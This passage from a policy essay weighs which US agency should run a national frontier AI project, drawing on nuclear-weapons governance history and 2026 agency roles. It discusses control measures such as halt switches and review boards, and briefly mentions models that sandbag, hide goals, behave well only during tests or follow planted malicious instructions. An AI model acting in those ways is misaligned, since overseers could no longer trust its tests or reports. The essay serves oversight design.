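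Congress could instead create a new department and write its mission from scratch. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency existed. Both proposed bodies would restrain developers. A department that trained frontier models itself would need far more people and equipment. It would also start without secure buildings or staff with security clearances, so it would probably have to borrow them from the Department of Energy or the Pentagon. If the project were as urgent as its supporters believe, the delay in setting up the department would be a serious drawback.

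The Department of Homeland Security is a less likely home for the project. A bipartisan bill would let the department order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Using that power would require the department to recognise an emergency and give an order, but not to know how to develop the model.

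### How civilian is Energy?

The Department of Energy seems the strongest civilian candidate to build models, but many of its advantages come from making nuclear weapons. Poneman acknowledges that the "bulk" of its activities relate directly or indirectly to the weapons complex, including the clean-up of old sites. The United States has more than 3,700 warheads, and the department also supplies the reactors for the navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Choosing it over the Pentagon might therefore make the project civilian more in name than in purpose.

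History partly supports this objection. The Los Alamos laboratory has designed nuclear weapons under the army, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Research and Development Administration and now the Energy Department. The department's AI plans are also partly military. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) proposes an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the weapons laboratories. It speculates that adversaries are using, or soon will use, AI agents on supercomputers to produce and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs each week. Senator Joe Manchin's *Department of Energy AI Act* of 2024, which proposed a larger AI role for the department, cited the classified computing that sustains the nuclear stockpile.

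The best reply is that the department also does a great deal of civilian science. Three of its 17 laboratories design or engineer nuclear weapons, while ten belong to its Office of Science and work on subjects such as particle physics, materials and climate. Two of the three supercomputers Poneman mentions are at science laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. If the project went to one of these, it would be surrounded mostly by civilian researchers.

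But this weakens Poneman's argument about secrecy, since much of the department's experience of guarding secrets comes from its weapons work. A project at Argonne would need stricter security, which might drive away the visiting scientists who make the laboratory useful. Los Alamos already has that security, but it also has the weapons mission. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* adds that the weapons laboratories have structural and cultural barriers to adopting AI, and suggests a separate organisation within them to avoid those barriers.

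Who sets the project's requirements may matter more than which department runs it. For nuclear warheads, the armed forces say what they need, a joint council of defence and energy officials settles the requirements, and the Energy Department's laboratories design the warheads. An AI project organised the same way would have civilian managers but largely military goals. To prevent that, Congress would need to write civilian tasks into the law and give the energy secretary the power to refuse military requests that would displace them.

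## The case for dividing control

A government can divide control of a national AI project, because building a model, testing it, using it and stopping it are separate jobs that different bodies could do. The United States already divides control of its nuclear weapons this way, among the Energy Department, the armed forces and the president.

The main argument for dividing control is that people who build something are poor judges of whether it is ready. A project head under orders to reach superintelligence before China will tend to interpret ambiguous safety test results generously, whether the project is run by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. Congress applied this reasoning to ordinary weapons in 1983, when it created a director of operational test and evaluation inside the Defense Department, partly because the armed services had been judging the weapons they wanted to buy. A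 major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. But the office depends on the defense secretary for its staff, and in 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that staff by about half.

### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed plan for dividing the powers of a centralised project, though she takes no position on whether the government should start one. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors on site. The board could also order technical teams to report to it.

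The project would need the board's permission at several checkpoints in the life of each model:

1. before training starts, once the plans are final;
2. after pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of data, and before post-training, which adjusts its behaviour;
3. before the project's own staff use the model, for example to speed up their research;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

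Each time, the technical teams would present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new testing method. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members the way presidents choose the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so any two could block a training run. No more than three commissioners can belong to one party. If the board copied that rule too, the two members from the other party could block a run together.

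She expects the board to refuse often. Scientists can't yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so she concludes that pauses are "likely to be necessary". She accepts the delay, but a government that set up the project to beat China might not.

Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking a designated senior colleague to stop it. While on duty, this colleague would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. If the matter was still unsettled by then, the board would decide whether to resume.

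The president could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection that could carry a shutdown signal. This is a weakness in the plan, because the board and the president would have the legal power to stop a run but would depend on one project employee to do it. A second switch, held by someone outside the project, would reduce this dependence at little expense.

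Two more groups would check the work without running it. An audit team would look for flaws in the project's safety methods, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one who monitored reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. A risk monitoring team would estimate, at each checkpoint, how likely the next step was to cause a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate this team from the people who manage the risks, because mixing the two jobs can distort how people see the danger. A 1983 National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, also called for a clear distinction between the jobs, but did not recommend separate staff because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate staff anyway, and suggests weekly meetings so that the two groups keep communicating.

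A geopolitics division, possibly an office in the Defense Department, would handle strategy. It would track Chinese progress and plan for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of the weights or an attempted coup by people inside the project. It would be strictly separate from the teams building AGI, who might otherwise exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. However, an office in the Defense Department would be independent of the builders only if another department ran the project.

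### Where safety ends and strategy begins

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board because the benefits and dangers of AGI "are not confined to the military sphere". She cites the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy. AGI's wide effects are a good reason to consult doctors and economists, but her board would judge only technical safety, for which expertise matters more than military background. She would consider people from DARPA, as well as from CAISI and independent testing groups such as METR. A better reason for civilian leadership is that board members must be free to say no to the president's project, and serving officers have to obey lawful orders.

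Choosing the experts for the board would be difficult. In a survey of 111 AI specialists, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how they rated the danger. Whoever chose the members could therefore largely determine the board's verdicts.

She would keep the board out of decisions about how to use AI against rivals or how to negotiate with them, but she admits in a footnote there is no "bright line" between safety and strategy. Fear of falling behind could change how much risk the members accept, even if they don't notice it. If the government wanted to use a model for forecasting, the board could test how often the model makes things up, but whether it is wise to rely on the model also depends on how adversaries would react and whether its forecasts might bring about the events they predict.

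The difficulty affects the board's main job as well as these marginal cases, because Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the risk team estimates a 1 per cent chance of losing control of a new model. Whether that is tolerable depends on what would happen if the United States waited, which depends in turn on what China is doing. The board is making strategy if it considers this, but if it doesn't, a president who believes that China is a month behind will be tempted to ignore its decision.

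Congress and the president could partly solve this by setting the acceptable risk in advance and leaving the board to decide whether a model meets it. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that reactor designers must show they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Elected leaders would then be responsible for the trade-off between safety and speed. They might still relax the limit in a crisis, but they would have to change a written rule to do it.

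### The NNSA's two divisions

The closest thing to a working example is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous branch of the Energy Department, which shares responsibility for nuclear weapons with the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) explains that the NNSA manages the warheads and the Defense Department mounts them on missiles, bombers and submarines. Power is also divided within the Energy Department, between the secretary and the head of the NNSA, and this second division has caused much more trouble.

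Congress created the NNSA after a spy scandal. In March 1999, amid allegations that China had stolen secrets of the W-88 warhead, President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) to examine security at the weapons laboratories. A panel under former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. It found that the laboratories had periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost, and that foreign scientists on temporary assignments had occasionally supervised staff with security clearances. Even after weeks of emergency measures, an employee could copy weapons secrets to a tape and walk out with it. The panel thought some very damaging leaks might have occurred but did not find conclusive proof of what China had obtained.

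Rudman's panel blamed the department's structure as well as its culture. So many layers of officials shared responsibility for security that "scores claim it, no one has enough to make a difference". Sandia, for instance, dealt with a local office of about 55 federal employees, a regional office of about 1,300 and several programme offices in Washington. When Clinton ordered reforms in February 1998, the department took more than a year to send the laboratories a plan to carry them out.

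The panel proposed moving the weapons work into a new agency, either semi-autonomous within the Energy Department or fully independent like NASA. Its members disagreed about which was better but agreed that the laboratories should never go to the Defense Department. Officials had considered that move in 1976, and senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had pushed for it in the 1980s. The panel rejected it briefly, on the grounds that Defense already had several semi-autonomous agencies to look after and that the old decision to keep weapons research in a civilian agency still made sense. Security was not among its reasons. The panel's model of good security was the National Reconnaissance Office, a part of the Defense Department that runs US spy satellites. Security officials there took part in decisions at every level, and their vote counted as much as a programme manager's.

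Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency, by a veto-proof margin according to the Hudson Institute's *After 20 Years, Let the NNSA Stand on Its Own*. Clinton signed the law but told his energy secretary, Bill Richardson, to do the new administrator's job himself until further notice, so the agency had little autonomy at first. In June 2000, Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* reported that two hard drives containing nuclear secrets had disappeared from Los Alamos and then turned up. Rudman's panel had recommended better computer security a year earlier.

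By 2013 Congress was worried enough to order another review, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Admiral Richard Mies. Augustine's preliminary verdict, reported in Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014), was that the "NNSA experiment" had failed as implemented. In *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Augustine and Mies (2014) told the Senate that the viability of the nuclear deterrent was not in question. They criticized the NNSA's management, citing confused authority, duplicate staffs, an aversion to risk, and a loss of trust between the NNSA and both Congress and the Pentagon.

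Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, explained why semi-autonomy had failed. The weapons work made up more than 40 per cent of the Energy Department's budget, and the secretary had to certify to the president each year that the warheads were safe and reliable, so no secretary would give up control of work he or she was personally responsible for. The panel therefore wanted to replace the NNSA with an office inside the department, where the secretary would set policy and a director serving at least six years would have full authority to carry it out. Mies said the panel had judged both the existing arrangement and an independent agency "clearly inferior" to this plan.

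The panel also declined to recommend a transfer to the Defense Department, as Jacobson (2014) had predicted in *NNSA Governance Advisory Panel Likely to Call for Strengthening NNSA Within DOE* a few months before the final report. Instead, it wanted to give the military side more influence. The Senate Armed Services Committee would have to approve the energy secretary's appointment, and the joint council that settles warhead requirements would have a larger role in drafting the president's guidance on nuclear weapons.

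The panel's advice warrants some caution. The Center for Public Integrity's *Advisory panel tells Congress nuclear weapons complex too big and too old* (2014) reported that many panel members had ties to the weapons contractors, and that the panel recommended fewer federal supervisors and an end to performance-related pay for those contractors. People under supervision often describe it as confusion and duplication, and sometimes they are right. Congress kept the NNSA semi-autonomous, and the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) reported that the situation had improved, which suggests that better management can make up for some faults of an awkward structure.

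Breaking Defense's opinion article *President Trump should secure America's nuclear future* (2026) calls for a fully independent agency, arguing that the NNSA came to value compliance over speed. In 1999, critics had complained that the laboratories were too careless. All these reviewers wanted a single clear chain of command over the weapons work, but Rudman's panel and the Augustine-Mies panel both left the use of the weapons to another department. The NNSA's history is therefore evidence against giving two people authority over the same decision, but not against giving them authority over different decisions.

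### Sharing control with allies

A government could also share power with other countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at sites with extensive security. He argues that it would be safer, less prone to misuse and more legitimate than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. The partners would agree on a pilot project, increase their investment gradually if it went well, and then merge the remaining frontier projects into it. Finally, they would seek agreements with adversaries.

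The partnership is one of four institutions in Belfield's plan. National regulators would review training runs. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that the regulators were doing their job, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The plan assumes that better models will keep needing vastly more computing power. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if, for example, developers found far more efficient methods.

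The effect on an American agency would depend on whether the allies had votes or only shares in the benefits. The Pentagon runs the F-35 fighter programme, although eight other countries helped to pay for its development. An AI partnership on those terms would leave the lead agency almost as powerful as it would be in a national project. If the allies could vote on training and use, the agency would become more like a manager working for several governments, and the president could not change the project's purpose alone. Once the remaining projects had joined, the United States would have no separate frontier programme to fall back on.

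This arrangement would last only if Washington wanted it to. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without Britain's consent, but Britain gave up that veto in 1948, when it had little to bargain with. Allies would start from a stronger position in AI. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, and some of the most important companies are Dutch, Japanese or Taiwanese. Their governments could ask for real votes in return for continued supply. They have less financial leverage, since American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

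### Which powers to separate

Outside checks catch errors only if the checkers don't share the builders' blind spots. Suppose the builders and the board each miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. But if both rely on the same tests, and the model has learned to behave well during tests, both will miss it nearly one time in ten. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that models may deliberately underperform or hide their goals. A board would therefore need its own testers and methods, not just the project's reports.

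Divided control is also slower, though how much this matters depends on the decision. Belfield notes that the most capable models take months to train and that companies plan each run well in advance, so a few weeks of review would often be tolerable. But one official should be able to act at once to stop a cyberattack on the data centre. Reviews would become harder if AI systems did most of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that a thirtyfold increase in the speed of development could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review, and she would put a hard limit on the increase. A race would create strong pressure to exceed that limit.

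The most important split is between building a model and approving the next step. The builders have the strongest reason to go ahead, and a mistake could be impossible to reverse. Estimates of China's progress should also come from outside the project, since they affect how much risk everyone else will accept. The power to use the finished system is harder to separate, because the people who train a model can also give it instructions. At a minimum, the project would need someone outside the training team to authorise important uses and keep a record of them.

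Several people should each have the power to order a halt without the others' agreement. An unnecessary halt usually causes a delay, whereas one that comes too late could be a disaster. Restarting should require wider agreement. But a single head should control the budget, hiring, daily orders and routine security, and answer for failures. Dividing these would repeat the confusion that Rudman's panel found at the Energy Department.

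Even a board created by Congress might not stay independent. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest existing model for the board's binding authority. A president who disliked the board's decisions could try to replace its members or leave their seats empty. Congress could make leaving seats empty useless by forbidding any new frontier training run without the required number of board votes, so that an empty board would halt the project.

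## How atomic energy was placed under civilian control

In 1946 the US Congress transferred the atomic bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission. Every side of the AI debate can draw on this history. The army had built the bomb in about three years, which seems to favour a defence-run AI project, but Congress wanted a civilian body to run the work in peacetime. The military and the commission spent the next two decades arguing over who should keep the finished weapons.

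The Manhattan Engineer District, an army organisation under General Leslie Groves, ran the wartime programme. In May 1945, before the first bomb test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on the bomb and to plan a peacetime law. All eight members were civilians, including the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, although the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes them as largely military officials. Two War Department lawyers wrote the first draft of the law, which would have put four officers and five civilians in charge of atomic energy.

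The version that reached Congress in October 1945, known as the May-Johnson bill, no longer reserved seats for officers. But they could still sit on the part-time board and hold the full-time posts of administrator and deputy administrator, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Since the board would have met only occasionally, an officer could have run the programme from day to day. Garisto's *December 1945* (2021) adds that people who broke the bill's secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison. Civilian control of the military was working normally throughout this episode, because civilians planned the bill and a civilian president endorsed it, but the bill still let soldiers hold the top jobs.

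### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Groves, Bush and Conant told the House that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. The history *The Manhattan Project* reports that the leading physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, where the army had its uranium plants, objected to it. They had tolerated military control of their research during the war, but now they wanted to publish and talk freely again. They lobbied Congress and wrote to newspapers, and some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, as TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported.

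People opposed the bill for several reasons. Byron Miller, a lawyer who had worked on the law that replaced it, wrote in 1948 that many people saw a simple choice between war and peace. Scientists also feared arbitrary decisions by officers who had little interest in understanding their work. A few people argued on constitutional grounds that armed forces trained to obey would not be responsive enough to the public.

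Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut got the Senate to create a special committee with himself as chairman, and on 20 December he introduced a substitute bill. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he also objected to making the commissioners work full-time, because more eminent people might accept a part-time post. A board overseeing an AI project would have the same difficulty recruiting full-time members, since many of the best-qualified people have well-paid jobs at AI companies.

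News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and strengthened Groves's side. The "Dissemination of Information" section of McMahon's original bill would have let scientists exchange basic findings freely. The committee renamed it "Control of Information" and made it much stricter. According to TIME's *THE CONGRESS*, the senators had agreed from the start that the United States should keep the secret, even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard. They disagreed only about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

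Senator Arthur Vandenberg then won an amendment that gave the armed forces a formal voice. His first version would have let a military committee review anything it thought relevant to national defence. After public protests, he accepted a narrower version limited to military applications. Truman signed the bill on 1 August. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied on it in Washington, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" (The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*).

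### What the 1946 Act set up

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The act barred members from other employment, which in practice kept serving military officers out, but it did not explicitly require members to be civilians. It required an officer to head the commission's Division of Military Application, which managed the weapons work, and gave the commission nine scientific and technical advisers "appointed from civilian life".

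Much of the commission's power came from owning all the country's fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Anyone who already had fissionable material had to give up ownership for compensation. The act also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material.

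The president kept the most important decisions. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. He could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or authorise the forces to make their own. Congress had therefore put a civilian agency in charge but let any later president give much of its work to the military without a new law.

The act also introduced Restricted Data, a category of automatically secret information that still covers nuclear weapons. It included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The rule applied to anyone who had the information, including a private inventor with no government contract. Someone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death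 penalty. Because the definition included power generation, a company needed secret information to build an ordinary power reactor.

Vandenberg's amendment led to the Military Liaison Committee, made up of representatives of the War and Navy departments. The commission had to consult the committee on everything the committee considered related to military applications. If they disagreed, the secretary of either department could appeal to the president. Vandenberg had said he did not want "a single closed door" to the committee or to Congress. The military got full information, but it could not vote on the commission's decisions or veto them.

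Congress oversaw the commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and Congress sent the committee every bill that was mainly about atomic energy. An AI project today would instead report to whichever committees oversaw its parent department.

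### Who kept the bombs

At the end of 1946 the commission took over the army's bombs as well as its factories. In April 1947 Truman learned that he had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and that no competent team was available to assemble them.

The armed forces soon asked for the weapons back. They argued in 1948 that a single chain of command should run from the president to combat units, because if two organisations shared a job, each might misunderstand what the other was doing and fail to act. They also said that crews needed to handle the bombs in peacetime if they were to trust them in war. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, refused. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supported him, saying that the bombs were too complex for soldiers to maintain and that the civilians who inspected them would also learn how to improve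 them.

Truman sided with the commission in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. He said that control of the programme, including custody of the weapons, was "the proper function of the civil authorities". But James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, recalled Truman telling him that they might revisit the matter, perhaps after the autumn elections.

Bradbury's technical argument soon weakened because the armed forces learned to do the work. By 1950 the storage site known as Baker had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs under the commission's supervision. The commission had too few staff to do this alone and didn't plan to hire more. The weapons then passed to the armed forces over 17 years.

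| Date | What the president approved |
|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Storage of non-nuclear bomb parts in Britain, on Guam and on one aircraft carrier, after the Korean War began |
| April 1951 | Transfer of a small number of nuclear cores, which went to Guam in June |
| September 1952 | The principle that the military should hold all weapons abroad, and as many at home as readiness required |
| June 1953 | More cores for carriers and for bases that the United States could use without another government's consent |
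| February 1959 | Transfer of all weapons already sent out to bases and ships, including the most powerful |
| February 1967 | Transfer of the remaining reserve |

The April 1951 decision shows how weak the commission's position had become. When Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for nuclear cores, he called the White House, but Truman had already decided to agree. By 1957 military officers were acting as the commission's custodians for the most powerful weapons at bases and on ships, so the remaining civilian custody was partly a formality.

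The Department of Defense's history attributes the change mainly to the growing number of weapons and the need to act faster. The stockpile grew to more than 12,000 weapons by 1959. A practice alert in 1955 exposed serious delays in transferring them, and missiles later cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes. The department was a party to the dispute, so its history may make the outcome look more natural than it was, but it also describes Lilienthal's and Bradbury's objections in detail.

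According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces held most of the nuclear stockpile from the 1950s but still needed the president's authority, given directly or in advance, to use it. The act itself contains no rule about who may order a nuclear attack.

### A civilian agency that mostly made weapons

The 1946 Act lists public welfare, free competition and world peace as goals, but makes them all subject to the "paramount objective" of defence and security. Defence also came first in spending. Edward F. Wilson puts total appropriations for atomic energy up to June 1953 at $12.1 billion. This includes civilian research, but the expensive projects were factories for bomb material. Savannah River, a South Carolina plant that made plutonium and tritium for weapons, cost over $1 billion. Civilian nuclear power had barely begun. An experimental reactor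 in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951, and the country's first full-scale civilian power station did not open until 1957.

The commission sometimes resisted the military's requests for more bombs. Lilienthal thought the requests were arbitrary, and he could find no evidence that the country needed a big increase in production. But a review for the president already included a draft recommendation for an increase by 23 September 1949, when Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb. After that, Lilienthal had little chance of stopping the increase. The military's requests could be extravagant. In the mid-1950s General James Gavin told the Joint Committee that the army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons.

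The biggest disagreement was over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the commission's civilian advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build one, and three of the five commissioners agreed. Truman overruled them in January 1950. McMahon, who had led the fight for civilian control, was among the strongest supporters of the new bomb, and his Joint Committee pressed the commission to make more weapons. Still, Truman heard serious objections from people inside his own programme who did not owe their careers to the armed forces, and he might not have heard them from a military administrator.

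Civilian status did less for scientific freedom than the campaigners of 1945 had hoped. Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had supported McMahon's bill, wrote to Lilienthal in 1948 to complain about the commission's leadership. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield* that he thought its leaders were too reluctant to upset conservative congressmen and the armed forces.

The new law also cut off Britain, which had sent many of its best scientists to the Manhattan Project and expected cooperation to continue. It prohibited sharing information even about industrial uses until Congress decided that effective international safeguards existed. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements with Britain, and McMahon later said that his law would have been different if he had known about them. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it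 in 1952. Full cooperation on weapons did not resume until 1958.

### The Soviet Union and France

Stalin chose an arrangement much closer to intelligence control. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he created a Special Committee to build the bomb and put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security police, in charge. Beria gave up that post a few months later but kept the bomb project until 1953. He supplied it with prisoners for construction work and with American designs that Soviet spies had stolen. Boris Vannikov, who had run the munitions industry, managed the factories, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov led the research, so industrial managers and scientists still ran much of the daily work.

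The project produced a copy of the American plutonium bomb in four years. It is hard to say how much Beria's methods contributed. He had a dictator's full support, first claim on a command economy and stolen designs to work from. Another minister with the same advantages might have done as well. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa soon left the project, then lost his institute and spent years in disgrace.

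The danger of such an arrangement appeared after Stalin's death. When the party leadership turned on Beria in July 1953, officials said that he had approved preparations for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test without telling the other leaders. They said this at a meeting called to condemn him, so they had strong reason to exaggerate. But the charge was at least plausible, because Beria ran the country's most secret project and had also spent years supervising the police who might have reported on it.

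France placed atomic energy under a civilian agency in October 1945, when General de Gaulle's government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (Atomic Energy Commission). The agency answered to the head of government, not the defence ministry. Its first scientific head, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist who opposed atomic weapons, and the government dismissed him in 1950. In 1952 parliament approved a plan for reactors that would produce plutonium in quantity. Officials presented it as an energy programme, although the plutonium could also be used in bombs.

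At the end of 1954 the commission, a civilian agency, set up a secret weapons office under a general, Albert Buchalet. The defence ministry supplied part of the money. No government publicly announced a decision to build a bomb until 1958, and France tested one in February 1960. The agency therefore helped successive governments move gradually towards a weapon with little public debate. Its civilian name made oversight harder in this case, because a reactor budget attracted less attention than a weapons budget would have.

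### What came from civilian control

Civilian commissions built nuclear weapons in the United States after the war and in France, while a security chief ran the Soviet program. In each case the head of government wanted the weapon, or at least the ability to make it, so the type of agency in charge doesn't explain why any of these countries built the bomb. Three cases are too few to show that the choice of department never matters, but they are strong evidence against the hope that a civilian department would by itself keep an AI project peaceful.

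Most of the secrecy came from the politics of the time. The May-Johnson bill, which would have kept more power for the army, also had strict secrecy rules, and the Canadian spy case made senators of both parties more cautious. Groves wanted tighter security than McMahon did, so an army programme would probably not have treated Britain more generously.

Civilian control had narrower effects. It delayed the transfer of nuclear cores to the armed forces until 1951, through the Berlin crisis and the first months of the Korean War. It gave the president a second source of advice on how many bombs to build and on the hydrogen bomb. It also kept weapons design separate from the forces that would use the weapons, and that separation has lasted. These gains were worthwhile, but all of them depended on a president willing to listen to the commission.

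The custody dispute illustrates a difficulty with giving an AI system to a civilian department and lending it to the military when necessary. Civilian custody of atomic bombs was practical while the armed forces had hours to fetch one, and became less practical as that time shrank. Defending a computer network can require decisions in seconds, so the military would want its own copy of the model from the beginning. A department that depended on military staff to run the system would find it difficult to refuse.

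### Where AI differs

The biggest difference from AI is that the government already owned the atomic programme, so in 1946 Congress only had to decide which officials should run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reported that, when it took over, the Manhattan District had more than 5,000 direct employees and its contractors had more than 50,000. Nearly all of them worked in government-funded plants, on a product that only the government bought. Truman could transfer everything with one executive order. Companies have the knowledge, staff and machines for frontier AI, so Congress would first have to buy, hire or compel them.

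The 1946 Act also relied on the scarcity of a material. Making a bomb took tons of uranium and enormous factories, so a government that owned the plutonium and enriched uranium could control who made weapons. Model weights, by contrast, can be copied in hours, and an agency that holds one copy can't be sure it holds the only one. Advanced chips are a closer equivalent to fissile material, but companies already own millions of them and use them for many things besides frontier models. A law that gave the government all these chips would disrupt much of the computer industry, whereas almost no business depended on plutonium in 1946.

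The Restricted Data rules would be harder to apply to AI than they were to atomic energy. In 1946 most of the practical knowledge of how to make a bomb was in government files or in the heads of people who had accepted secrecy rules during the war. Researchers have already published a great deal about how to train AI models, and many of those who know the rest are foreign citizens or have worked for several companies. Congress could make new AI discoveries secret from the moment they exist, but much more would already be known outside government than in 1946.

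Congress also had time to debate atomic energy for ten months, after the war had ended and while no other country had the bomb. Supporters of a national AI project expect to set it up during a race, when a president may choose whichever agency can start soonest. The army got the original bomb programme in much the same way. Civilian scientists had led the early research, and in 1942 President Roosevelt put the army in charge of building the plants because it knew how to manage construction on that scale.

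## Which agencies hold government AI powers in 2026

No American agency is known to run a frontier AI project, but several already hold some of the powers such a project would need. They test and buy models, supply computing power and decide who gets early access. In 2024 a civilian institute was the government's main point of contact for AI companies. By December 2026 the NSA, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had all taken some of its influence, mostly through presidential orders and appointments.

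### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. It divided the testing of frontier models by subject:

- The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, became the companies' main contact. Within 180 days it was to try to test at least two models before their public release, looking for help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers.
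- The NSA, through its AI Security Center, was to develop classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks.
- The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, was to develop classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

Testing was divided according to which secrets each agency held. A tester needs to know the right answers to judge whether a model can help someone design a warhead, and those answers are Restricted Data, so the institute's staff could not have written such a test on their own. However, companies took part voluntarily, and no agency was responsible for combining the results into a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

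Civilian testing of AI models continued under President Trump, with more attention to China. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office but left the memorandum in force for another 16 months. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it as the companies' main contact. The administration's AI Action Plan that July also assigned it to evaluate foreign models. In September CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

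Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026, as Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) explains. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to 15 officials, including the secretaries of war and energy and the heads of the CIA and FBI. The commerce secretary is not among them, but this omission has limited significance because the new memorandum is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI, and CAISI does not need a presidential memorandum to test models. However, CAISI no longer has a national security directive backing its role as the companies' main contact, as it did under Biden.

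The new memorandum gives most of the tasks that have deadlines to the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence, the NSA and the government's budget and personnel offices. The Pentagon must revise its policy on autonomous weapons and make it easier to buy advanced models from several suppliers, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. Companies would still own their models, but security officials would take more interest in how well those models were protected.

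Small Wars Journal describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order signed three days earlier as a more "custodial" approach to the industry. The two readings are compatible because Trump wanted the security agencies both to adopt AI faster and to know sooner what the companies had built.

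### The Genesis Mission

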